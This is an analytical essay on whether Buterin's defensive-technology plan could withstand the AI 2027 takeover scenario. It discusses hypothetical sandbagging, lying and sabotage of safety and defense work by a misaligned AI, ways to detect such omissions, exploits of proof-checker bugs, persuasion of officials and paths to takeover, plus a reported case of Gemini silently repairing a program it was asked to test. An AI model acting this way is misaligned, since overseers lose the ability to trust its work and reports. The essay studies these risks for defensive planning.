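Even with an honest analyzer, the official would sometimes have to choose between two AIs that disagreed. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this called debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge who may know less than they do. The researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this in debates about subjective questions, but left open whether it would hold for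 highly capable AI.

In the thread on Kokotajlo's repost, Lukas Finnveden expected debate to stop working at some level of AI capability, because the judge might not have access to the decisive information, or a dishonest AI could make an argument so complicated that nobody could find the flaw. Tom Davidson thought that strong evidence might still be easy to understand, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company or had known a correct answer and withheld it. He conceded that a misaligned AI might stick to plots too complicated for another AI to expose, but pointed out that this would limit its options.

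AI 2027's race ending already includes AIs that check a stronger one. OpenBrain's weaker models read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies. When staff ask about this, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for people and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The alignment team becomes more suspicious and writes urgent memos, which the company ignores.

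People also make two of the most important mistakes without much help from a persuasive AI. Before Agent-5 exists, the oversight committee hears the safety team's warning and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A month later, China offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them.

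This supports Buterin's decision to focus on a few powerful people. If just two of the six committee members had changed their votes, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. But they had already heard the warning, so a tool for spotting manipulation would probably not have changed their minds. They needed stronger evidence about Agent-4, or less fear of falling behind China.

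## How quickly could the defenses be put in place?

Air filters, respirators and small verified kernels already exist, but few people have them. Deployment lag is the time between a defense becoming technically possible and enough people using it to matter. Several people who responded to Buterin thought this lag would be too long.

Yudkowsky asked about AI-induced psychosis to challenge anyone who hopes that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. In the same comment on Kokotajlo's repost, he added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses. Such research can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

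President Trump had in fact ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind two months earlier, in May 2025. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, and the order only restricted a hazard, without providing defenses such as filters or vaccines.

Viliam guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would prepare, and thought a patient attacker could keep the number low by making preparation seem low-status or by distracting people with culture wars. But his guess is about individuals who buy their own equipment. Utilities chlorinate water for everyone, including people who have never thought about cholera. Buterin's lamps and sewage monitoring could work the same way, so their benefit would depend mainly on whether cities and employers install them.

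Kokotajlo predicts that nobody could build the tools before 2028. This is a good objection to the AI analyzers for officials and the wearable device that prints vaccines, but not to respirators, which a government could order today.

Buterin concedes much of this for today's world, where people are "slow and lazy" and government offices still use pen and paper for no good reason. But in the AI 2027 scenario, he expects the second-strongest AI to have the lamps, filters and sensors in place by 2030.

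### Labor and permission

Buterin is right about the physical work, as a rough estimate shows. The United States has about six million commercial buildings and 140 million homes. If refitting takes 100 robot-hours per commercial building and ten per home, the total is two billion robot-hours. A million robots working twenty hours a day would finish in 100 days, and in the race ending, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Somebody would also have to make the lamps and filters, but that is a small job for an economy that doubles in less than a year.

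Getting permission would take much longer. The robot factories are in the special economic zones, where the usual rules don't apply, so the attacker needs one agreement per country and then has a single compliant builder. But the lamps have to go into buildings owned by millions of people, and each owner has to agree to the work, pay for it and let the robots in.

Suppose installing equipment in an office tower requires approval from the landlord, the main tenant, the insurer and a city inspector, one after another, and each takes three months. The project then takes a year of approvals and a day of installation. A robot that could install the equipment in an hour would save less than a day, so faster machines barely help unless the approvals get faster too.

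Governments can speed up approvals when they are frightened enough. In AI 2027, Washington and Beijing waive their rules because each believes the other is building terrifying weapons. Fear of disease could also lead them to order every landlord to install air filters, but nobody in power in the story is afraid of disease. So the scenario assumes that fear will speed up the arms race and not the defenses. That is believable, since the AIs are advising both governments, but it is a political assumption that has little to do with how fast technology can move.

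The attacker has to wait for construction as well. Tom Davidson pointed out in the thread that a takeover would face delays of several years, just like a broad rollout of defensive infrastructure. Even with its zones, the AI in the race ending needs about two and a half years after the first superintelligence. But the AI can choose to strike once its own preparations are finished, while a city's filters have to be running on whatever day the attack comes.

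### How long protection has taken to spread

Smoke alarms are a good comparison for Buterin's sensors because both are cheap and work without effort from the people they protect. About a fifth of American homes had a smoke alarm in the late 1970s, and more than nine-tenths did by the mid-1990s. Seat belts took much longer. New American cars had to have them from 1968, but only about one in seven people in the front seats wore them in the early 1980s, and the share didn't reach nine in ten until about 2016. Most of the delay was in getting people to use belts that were already in their cars.

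Covid vaccines spread far faster. A year after the first countries began vaccinating the public in December 2020, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose. But in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had, and about a quarter of Americans were still unvaccinated even though the vaccine was free. Fear and public money can evidently shorten a rollout from decades to a year or two. But people feared Covid because it was already killing people, and the weapon in AI 2027 is designed to give no such warning.

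Surveys of AI use show how quickly organizations adopt a useful tool that requires no construction. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, 18 percent of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and firms expected the share to reach 22 percent within six months. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reports that the share was just over 21 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

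If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, that pace would bring it to 88 percent in about 2035, the coverage Buterin's three biodefenses would need against a disease with an R0 of 6. The estimate depends heavily on a rise of only three points. Adoption was growing faster before the Census Bureau changed its question in late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) puts the growth at 68 percent in the year to September. Even if the odds that a firm uses AI (users divided by non-users) grew by 68 percent every year from now on, adoption would take more than six years to reach 88 percent.

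A firm counts as an AI user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks, which is much easier than refitting a building. The firms that would do the refitting are also among the slowest to adopt AI. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that, nationally, construction, transportation and agriculture lag well behind finance and professional services. Census figures up to August 2026, collected in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, also show a gap by size, with more than a third of the largest firms using AI, compared with about a fifth of the smallest.

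Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Allen reports that about 41 percent of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, more than twice the share of firms that reported using AI. The surveys ask different questions, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that Buterin's personal analyzer could spread sooner than his lamps, because an official can install it without a landlord's permission.

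These figures are better evidence about the years before superintelligence, when ordinary institutions would have to do most of the preparing. None of them measures how adoption would go in an emergency or when a superintelligence manages it.

Recent US government spending doesn't suggest much urgency. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, even though some of the Covid vaccines developed fastest used mRNA. The White House's 2026 budget proposal asked for a cut of about $490 million at CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. That proposal wasn't a final budget, and these two items don't give a full picture of government spending. Private companies have put in new money, including more than $100 million for Anthropic's effort to secure critical software, but a software company has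 less reason to pay for ventilation in schools.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on a series of crisis exercises, still lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities the American government could develop.

### Could AI manage its own adoption?

Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's writers, argues in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that history may be a poor guide to the speed of adoption if AI can organize the adoption itself. A company that wanted computers had to hire IT staff and security experts and buy specialist software. An AI that can do most office jobs could do all of that work itself. It could start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning staff training the day after the company signed a contract. Alexander expects this effect to dominate once AI is superintelligent.

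Even so, he doesn't expect AI to spread very fast. He defines the diffusion gap as the time from when an AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. For comparison, he says personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He also thinks superhuman AI will more likely than not arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading.

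Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. He notes that it has delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. He expects AI to begin in jobs that need no approval and win over regulators with its record there. That route is less promising for Buterin's defenses, because immune boosters are medicines, and lamps and ventilation come under safety and building rules. A drug regulator couldn't judge whether an immune booster is safe from AI's good record in accounting.

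An AI could still make the approvals much quicker by surveying each building, filling in the forms, arranging a loan and answering the inspector's questions overnight. In the office tower example, cutting each approval from three months to a week would reduce the total from a year to a month. But the landlord would have to trust the AI proposing to install equipment throughout the building, and in AI 2027 that trust would be misplaced.

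Slow adoption also protects people to some extent. Alexander estimates a 25 percent chance that an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would become unstoppable within three years of human-level AI, and a 50 percent chance within ten. He gives the same numbers for the diffusion gap. He thinks an AI would probably need to be widely deployed to reach that position. If businesses and armies are slow to adopt AI, that delays the attacker as well as the defenders.

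But he says the easiest way for an AI to reach that position is persuasion, which might work before AI is either widespread or fully superintelligent. Deployment lag hurts defenders most in this case, because an AI that has won over a few hundred officials can get its zones and factories from them while everyone else is still waiting for filters. Buterin's decision to protect officials first therefore makes sense both because they are influential and because there are few enough of them to protect quickly.

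### How much time is left?

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. They now forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder in AI 2027. That bar is met when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks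 that take one year.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

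The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting point. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low. If the true figure is 1.2, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the milestone moves to spring 2029. If the gain starts at 1 but takes ten months to double, the milestone moves to early 2030.

The group estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

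The table extends the April medians to an attack. For the time from automated coder to superintelligence, it uses a calculation by Lifland, published by the AI Futures Project. This step would take about a year with Kokotajlo's settings, or 1.75 years with Lifland's value for one setting, how quickly AIs get better at choosing which research to do. The last row adds the two and a half years between superintelligence and the attack in AI 2027's race ending.

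| Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superintelligence | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| Attack, if it came as long after superintelligence as in the race ending | End of 2031 | Late 2034 |

Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and neither man has made the forecast in the last row. On this estimate, defenders would have five to eight years from late 2026, rather than about four if AI 2027 were exactly on schedule. That is enough time for a determined government to refit schools and stockpile respirators, but much less than smoke alarms took.

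The forecasts also leave out deliberate slowdowns. According to the August update, they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so government intervention could push back every date in the table.

### Slowing down to prepare

Both sides agree that more time would help the defenders, but how to gain that time is less clear. Buterin was glad that American legislators had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But after the failure of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, he was less sure what to try next. He settled on a treaty covering the most advanced computing hardware.

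Hardware is easier to control than software because few companies can make it. Astral Codex Ten explains how this would work under *AI 2040*, the plan by Kokotajlo's group. America and China would jointly supervise the handful of factories that make AI chips and send new chips only to licensed customers. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and data centers' heavy electricity use, which the group estimates would locate 98.5 percent of them. The chips would go into data centers that inspectors from both countries could monitor using equipment that engineers could have ready in one or two years.

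The group calculates that if one side hid the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with it. The monitoring is cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the extra cost at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

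Buterin's main worry about such a treaty is that armed forces will demand an exemption. He considers military-adjacent actors the primary source of risk, and he thinks a treaty that exempted them could make things worse. Civilian hospitals and software companies would lose access to better AI while militaries kept improving theirs. In AI 2027, the misaligned AIs also get their drones from the militaries.

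A slowdown could delay the defenses too, since Buterin expects AI to write the proofs and design the medicines. *AI 2040* proposes to address this by slowing the research that makes AI more powerful while letting people use the AI they have. Kokotajlo complained to Rodriguez that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. One of his group's more modest proposals would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. Under that rule, a builder could use AI to plan a ventilation refit, but the next model would take longer to develop.

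The treaty may never happen. Kokotajlo's group gives their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. Alexander is more hopeful about slowdowns generally. He gives a 40 percent chance that America and China agree on a well-designed pause before it is too late to stop a hostile AI, but only 15 percent if America decided it wanted a pause now and opened negotiations. He thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 more years.

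Pausing AI also has dangers. Alexander guesses that over thirty years, humanity would have a 5 percent chance of destroying itself with biological weapons and another 5 percent chance of doing so with nuclear weapons. Better biodefense would reduce the biological risk, so Buterin's program would be useful during a pause even if nobody ever built a misaligned superintelligence.

Agreements between rivals also tend to break down, and chips would keep accumulating in the meantime, so a renewed race could be even faster than the original. Kokotajlo therefore wants both countries to agree in advance that if the deal collapses, they will destroy the data centers built during it. If a treaty failed after eight years, though, the defenses people had installed in that time, such as filters, respirators and verified software, would still be there.

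## Who would build the defenses if the leading AI is misaligned?

Ordinary factories already make filters and respirators, but Buterin's more ambitious defenses need powerful AI. Kokotajlo's most frequent reply is that in the race ending, this AI is the attacker. The leading companies have absorbed or beaten their rivals by 2028, so people have no one else to ask for these defenses.

Suppose a city's health department orders a network of virus detectors. A laboratory designs them with an assistant derived from Agent-5, robots in a special economic zone build them, and another of Agent-5's products decides which readings deserve an alarm. Even if the department has excellent staff and plenty of money, it is relying for its defense on the AI it may need protection from.

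Abram Demski made the same point in the thread, writing that if a defense threatened to block the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo expected this to happen with the wearable device that prints vaccines, because only OpenBrain's AIs and their derivatives would be developing it. He accepted that academics or small companies might discover in 2028 how to make an aligned human-level AI, but he thought that would be too late, and that OpenBrain and its AI might hold these groups back with regulation and distractions.

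A misaligned AI in charge of defense projects could do most of them well and deliberately fail at the few that mattered. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does this with alignment research, underperforming only on the small fraction that might solve alignment or expose its scheming. If it stopped being useful, the staff would notice and train that behavior away.

### Would anyone notice?

This works only if the failures look innocent, and Tom Davidson doubted that they would. If people caught the AI missing an insight it should have had, he argued, they could train it to stop holding back, and the training might even remove its misalignment. He proposed that OpenBrain's staff test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment.

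Some omissions are stronger evidence of misalignment than others, depending on the idea left out. Two lists of 50 ideas would differ a lot even if the AI were honest. If an honest AI had a 60 percent chance of including each of the experts' ideas, it would leave out 20 on average, give or take three or four. An AI that deliberately left out three more would look much the same.

Now suppose that nearly all the experts name one idea, such as cleaner indoor air, and an honest AI has a 5 percent chance of leaving it out. If a saboteur would certainly leave it out, then a saboteur is 20 times as likely as an honest AI to do so. Someone who was 10 percent confident that the AI was misaligned should be 69 percent confident after seeing the omission. The test is therefore most useful for defenses that people already know are important, and Buterin names several in his essay.

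Comparing lists can reveal that a project is missing, but an AI could include cleaner air and then do the work poorly, which is the second of Demski's possibilities. Research on spotting bad work is discouraging so far. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested auditors on sabotage by a human expert playing the misaligned AI, since current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own.

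Kokotajlo thought it would be "pretty easy" for the AI to avoid suspicion, and he used OpenAI as a comparison. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentration of power, he argued, they would invest in better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory everywhere. They don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no strong consensus that they should. In the same way, OpenBrain and its AI could fund showy d/acc projects but not the ones that would stop a takeover.

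He then applied Davidson's test to OpenAI. If outside experts ranked 50 ideas for preventing concentration of power, he thought it quite plausible that OpenAI would not be pursuing any of the top ten. He saw nobody making a fuss about this, and didn't think a fuss would work.

Lukas Finnveden disagreed with the last part. He wrote that a few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but that an overwhelming majority of civil society together with the American government would have a large one. He thought OpenBrain's influence over its AIs was more like the second case. This seems right, since a company can retrain its model or switch it off, which the public can't do to a company. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted d/acc and ran Davidson's test, Finnveden expected this to affect the AIs substantially.

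Kokotajlo granted this for a company that distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it and worried instead about competitors, terrorists and China. Perhaps a few employees lower down would be suspicious. They would not want to die, but they would be unable to tell whether the AI was behaving reasonably or was evil. Some would conclude that it was evil but fail to persuade enough of their colleagues. Davidson conceded that OpenBrain probably wouldn't put in the effort his test required and that it was unclear how much the test would help, but he was still more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

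Kokotajlo's view fits the story, in which the safety team had stronger evidence than a missing idea and still lost the vote. But the test doesn't have to depend on suspicion as much as he suggests. Accountants audit companies that nobody suspects of fraud, and a government could likewise require a comparison with outside experts before a company gave defensive work to a new model. A few dozen experts could write their list in a few weeks, and leaders who trusted their AI might readily agree to the test because they would expect the AI to pass.

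In AI 2027, Agent-2 is mostly aligned and Agent-3 isn't scheming, so OpenBrain could also ask both for the best defenses before Agent-4 exists, and keep the answers to compare with later ones. Agent-3 might flatter the staff by listing their favorite projects, but it would have no takeover plan to protect.

Getting leaders to act on a bad result is harder. At 69 percent confidence, an innocent explanation is still quite plausible, and a committee afraid of losing to China will look for one.

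### Could people tell whether the AI is aligned?

Davidson's test is an indirect way to learn whether the AI deserves trust. Lifland thought that whether people in 2028 could work out how to evaluate alignment directly mattered more than whether they could make an aligned human-level AI. If they could evaluate it, they would know whether to let Agent-5 build anything, and they would have far better grounds for going back to a weaker model than the circumstantial evidence in the story.

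Without such a method, they couldn't tell whether Davidson's retraining had worked. AI 2027 describes this problem with Agent-3, which sometimes makes up data before its honesty training. It does this less often as the training goes on, but the staff don't know whether it has become more honest or better at lying. They would be equally unsure about an AI that stopped omitting good ideas after retraining.

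The misaligned AIs may themselves know how to align an AI. To make Agent-5 loyal, Agent-4 has to learn how goals work inside a neural network. People could use the same knowledge to examine or realign Agent-4, so it gives them confusing explanations of its research. Lifland thought that a superintelligence could probably keep the method secret, but that having to hide it for a long time might significantly constrain AIs only somewhat smarter than people.

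His point is stronger if AI develops more slowly than in the story. Lifland's own settings put about a year more between automated coding and superintelligence than the race ending does, so AIs at the intermediate stages might have to keep the secret for much longer while people used them for alignment research every day.

### Which defenses can people check for themselves?

People don't need to trust the designer of a device if they can measure what it does. The table compares some of Buterin's defenses on this basis.

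| Defense | What people can measure | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Air filter | Airflow, and the number of particles before and after the filter | Very little, if it contains no software |
| Germicidal lamp | Ultraviolet output, with a light meter | That it works the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Small verified program | Whether a proof checker accepts the proof | The checker, the specification and the hardware |
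| Vaccine | Infections and side effects among volunteers in a trial | That it has no delayed side effects and would work against a disease that isn't spreading yet |
| Model that looks for new viruses in sewage data | How often it reports harmless test material that the laboratory added | That it would report the one virus that mattered |
| Personal AI that detects manipulation | How often it catches manipulation that testers wrote | That it would also warn its owner about its own designer |

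Filters and lamps are the easiest defenses to check, partly because a city could use light meters and particle counters that engineers built before any AI could have tampered with them. In the thread, Viliam imagined an AI that supplied filters against every virus except its own, though he conceded that this might be impossible. It would be very difficult with an ordinary filter, which traps viruses of the same size equally well.

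Random testing also favors the inspector. To make much difference to an epidemic, an AI would have to spoil a large share of the filters. If half of them were useless, an inspector who tested ten at random would miss the problem about one time in a thousand. If 1 percent were useless, she would have to test about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one, but so few bad filters would hardly matter.

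This is true only of simple equipment. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on real roads. A lamp with a chip and a network connection could cheat similarly. A careful buyer would prefer lamps with ordinary switches, and would measure some of them in the offices and schools where people use them.

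Vaccines are harder to judge, but a good trial doesn't depend on the honesty of the vaccine's designer. Doctors randomly assign volunteers to get the vaccine or a placebo, then count how many in each group get sick. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine trial in 2020 had about 44,000 participants. The main analysis counted 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, a difference that a poor vaccine would not have produced.

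The trial could give a clear answer because Covid was already spreading. Nobody could run such a trial for a virus that exists only in an attacker's laboratory. A trial can also miss rare side effects. If none of 22,000 vaccinated volunteers suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000, or more than a million people if everyone in the world got the vaccine. That would be terrible, but far from extinction. In AI 2027, American regulators are still reviewing new medicines in 2028, so people would still have this check then, provided the regulators didn't leave the analysis to Agent-5.

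The model that reads sewage data is the hardest biodefense to check. If a laboratory secretly adds harmless test material to 1,000 samples and the model flags 990 of them, the laboratory knows that the model usually works. But a saboteur would want the model to fail only once, and random testing, which is good at finding widespread faults, could easily miss that. A simpler program that searches for known sequences would catch fewer new viruses, but engineers could read all of its code.

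So Kokotajlo's reply is a strong objection to relying on the monitoring models and personal analyzers, but a weak one to relying on filters and lamps. The AI could refuse to make lamps, but the companies that make them today wouldn't need its help.

### Could an AI fool a proof checker?

Proofs look like the best candidate for work people could accept from an AI that nobody trusts. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark imagines an AI writing both the code and the proof, while people supply only the specification and a small proof checker.

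Thane Ruthenis disagreed. He thought a superintelligence would rig any tools it gave people for verifying a bargain with it, even if they insisted on mathematical proof. The tools would exploit bugs in the proof checkers, or flaws in human minds that would make people misunderstand what the tools did.

He is right that proof checkers have bugs. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians and companies write proofs, relies on a small trusted program called a kernel to check them. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the disproof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. A checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any claim, including that a faulty pump controller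 is safe.

Another problem appeared in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsense proof of the theorem. The security company's researchers found this flaw, which was outside the kernel, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean isn't the only proof language with such bugs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reports of bugs that let people prove falsehoods in Agda, and nine of those reports were still open.

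Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AIs trained by trial and error "will exploit every shortcut". The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* adds that an AI trained until it could beat both Lean's kernel and its monitors could probably fool many people too.

On the other hand, Kiran Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug three days after the false proof appeared, and the developers released a fix one hour later. A false proof about a pump controller might have gone unnoticed for much longer, though, because it would attract less attention than a disproof of a famous conjecture.

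Lean's developers have also prepared for dishonest proofs. Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which need stronger checks. For the second kind, the developers offer a tool called Comparator. It processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox, checks the result again outside it, and confirms that the AI proved the requested statement and not a similar one. According to the manual, these checks are meaningful only if the original statement is correct and the sandbox is safe. People also have to trust the operating system and the hardware.

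Several teams have written their own kernels for Lean, in different programming languages. A presentation by Lean (2026) points out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists independent kernels among the three main ways to make a proof system more reliable, along with testing and formally verifying the checker. An attacker would need a false proof that every kernel accepted, which is much harder to find than one that a single kernel accepts, unless all the programmers had made the same mistake.

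Even a superintelligence can't exploit a bug that isn't there. Metamath, a simpler proof system than Lean, has checkers only a few hundred lines long. At the invented rate used earlier for good code, 0.1 exploitable flaws per 1,000 lines, a 300-line checker would have about a 3 percent chance of containing one. Many people could read all 300 lines, and the weaker AIs of 2026 and 2027 could help them look for mistakes. They could then run the checker on an old computer with no network connection. For the checker, then, Ruthenis's claim that the tools are guaranteed not to work is too strong.

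His point about human minds is harder to answer. A proof can be valid and still not mean what its readers think. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to create a test for a deliberately broken sorting program. Gemini repaired the program, tested the repaired version and reported that it passed. The paper still argues that formal proof can help secure AI, mainly through hardened checkers and better ways of working out and validating specifications.

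Some statements leave more room for misunderstanding than others. "This program never writes outside its own memory" is short, and engineers can write it without an AI's help. Proving "This vaccine is safe" would require a mathematical model of the human body, and the proof would be only as good as the model. Omohundro acknowledges that weak models of the world are often good enough against a human adversary, but that a powerful AI would look for their weaknesses. Ruthenis was writing about a proof that a superintelligence will keep a bargain, which would also need a model of the superintelligence.

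Buterin's trusted cores are much closer to the memory example. If engineers write the specifications and build the checkers before Agent-4 arrives, they could later accept a proof from Agent-5 with some confidence. But they would still need Agent-5 to write the proof, and Agent-5 could say that the problem was too difficult. People would then have to decide whether to believe it, as with Davidson's missing ideas.

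## Could a slightly weaker rival AI protect people?

If Agent-5 claimed that a proof was too difficult, people could ask another company's AI to try it. The same AI could design virus detectors, read the sewage data and tell officials which evidence Agent-5 had left out. Most of Buterin's plan depends on a rival like this, nearly as strong as the leading AI and working for people, but the race ending doesn't have one.

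### Copying the attacker's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives a general reason to think that people with good AI of their own could hold out against a misaligned one. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy and gain about as much. If the AI gets rich by running companies, people can also get rich by having their own AI run companies. The influence they gain has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

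Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99 percent of the total. They could probably do better, since a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful.

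Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build AI that works for them. A misaligned AI can gain influence by building a smarter AI that shares its goals. People can't do the same if every smart AI they build has different goals from theirs.

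Other failures on his list come from differences between attack and defense. An AI could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat because the AI can't get sick. People also spend most of their resources on living their lives. If they put only a tenth into the contest, an AI that had 1 percent of all resources and put in everything would get about 9 percent of the influence.

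In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to, because they could tell an aligned AI to acquire flexible influence for them and let it work out how. But that AI would have to be about as clever as its rival.

In AI 2027, about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 belongs to neither OpenBrain nor China. If equally clever, aligned AIs ran on all of it, they would have 2.3 times the attackers' resources, so they could cope as long as defending took no more than 2.3 times the resources of attacking. If defending took ten times as much, they would need 91 percent of the world's AI computing power. A first strike that killed nearly everyone would also leave nobody to copy the attack.

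This advantage is also temporary. In AI 2027, the misaligned AIs run the robot economies of both superpowers by 2029. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's essay that he worries most about cases where people fail to solve alignment but deploy misaligned AIs anyway. He would expect those AIs to end up with most of the resources.

### How much is a six-month lead worth?

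Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome. He fears that the stronger AI would find a strategy the defenders' AI hadn't thought of, or a way to sabotage the defenders' countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research.

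Six months is a long time in his scenario because research goes so fast. When Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster than people could alone. At that rate, six months of work produces 25 years of ordinary progress. The table shows how much ordinary progress a lead represents at different research speeds.

| Lead | 4 times faster (March 2027) | 50 times faster (September 2027) | 250 times faster (November 2027) |
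|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 months | 4 years | 21 years |
| Three months | 1 year | 12.5 years | 62.5 years |
| Six months | 2 years | 25 years | 125 years |

The table assumes research speed stays constant for the whole lead, but in the story it keeps rising. A company six months behind in September 2027 would have the AI that OpenBrain had in March. Adding up the scenario's speeds over those months gives a gap of roughly seven years, because research was only four times faster at the start. By December, a six-month gap would equal about a century. These figures cover only better training methods. OpenBrain can't accumulate chips 50 times faster, so the gap in the AIs' abilities would be smaller than the figures suggest.

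Tom Davidson wasn't worried by a six-month delay, because he expected both the takeover and the defenses to take years. The scenario's timeline supports his view. A rival that followed OpenBrain's path six months later would have its own superintelligence in June 2028, two years before the attack. That is plenty of time to make and install air filters, if building owners agree to them.

But the leader would have to leave the rival alone until then, and Kokotajlo expects the leader to absorb its competitors or drive them out of business first. It would not need factories to do either. A regulator who trusted Agent-5 could close a small company in weeks after hearing that the company's AI was unsafe.

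A lead therefore helps most in work limited mainly by how fast an AI can think, such as lobbying, hacking and research, and least in construction. A rival that already had a government's protection and its own data centers might survive being six months behind, but a startup renting computers from one of the leader's partners probably wouldn't.

The leading AI companies in 2026 are closer together than OpenBrain and its competitors are in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of the year. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first result from Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about a month, while open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones.

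By Kokotajlo's standard, then, a second large company would be close enough to help, and open models would be borderline. But these comparisons only cover models that outsiders could test, and a company may have a stronger one that it hasn't shown anyone. We also don't know whether the gaps would last. If open models were still four to seven months behind when research was going 50 times faster, they would be missing 17 to 29 years of progress at the ordinary pace. The gap could shrink if ideas leaked or followers trained on the leader's output, or grow if the leader stopped releasing its best models, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

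### Would the rival be aligned?

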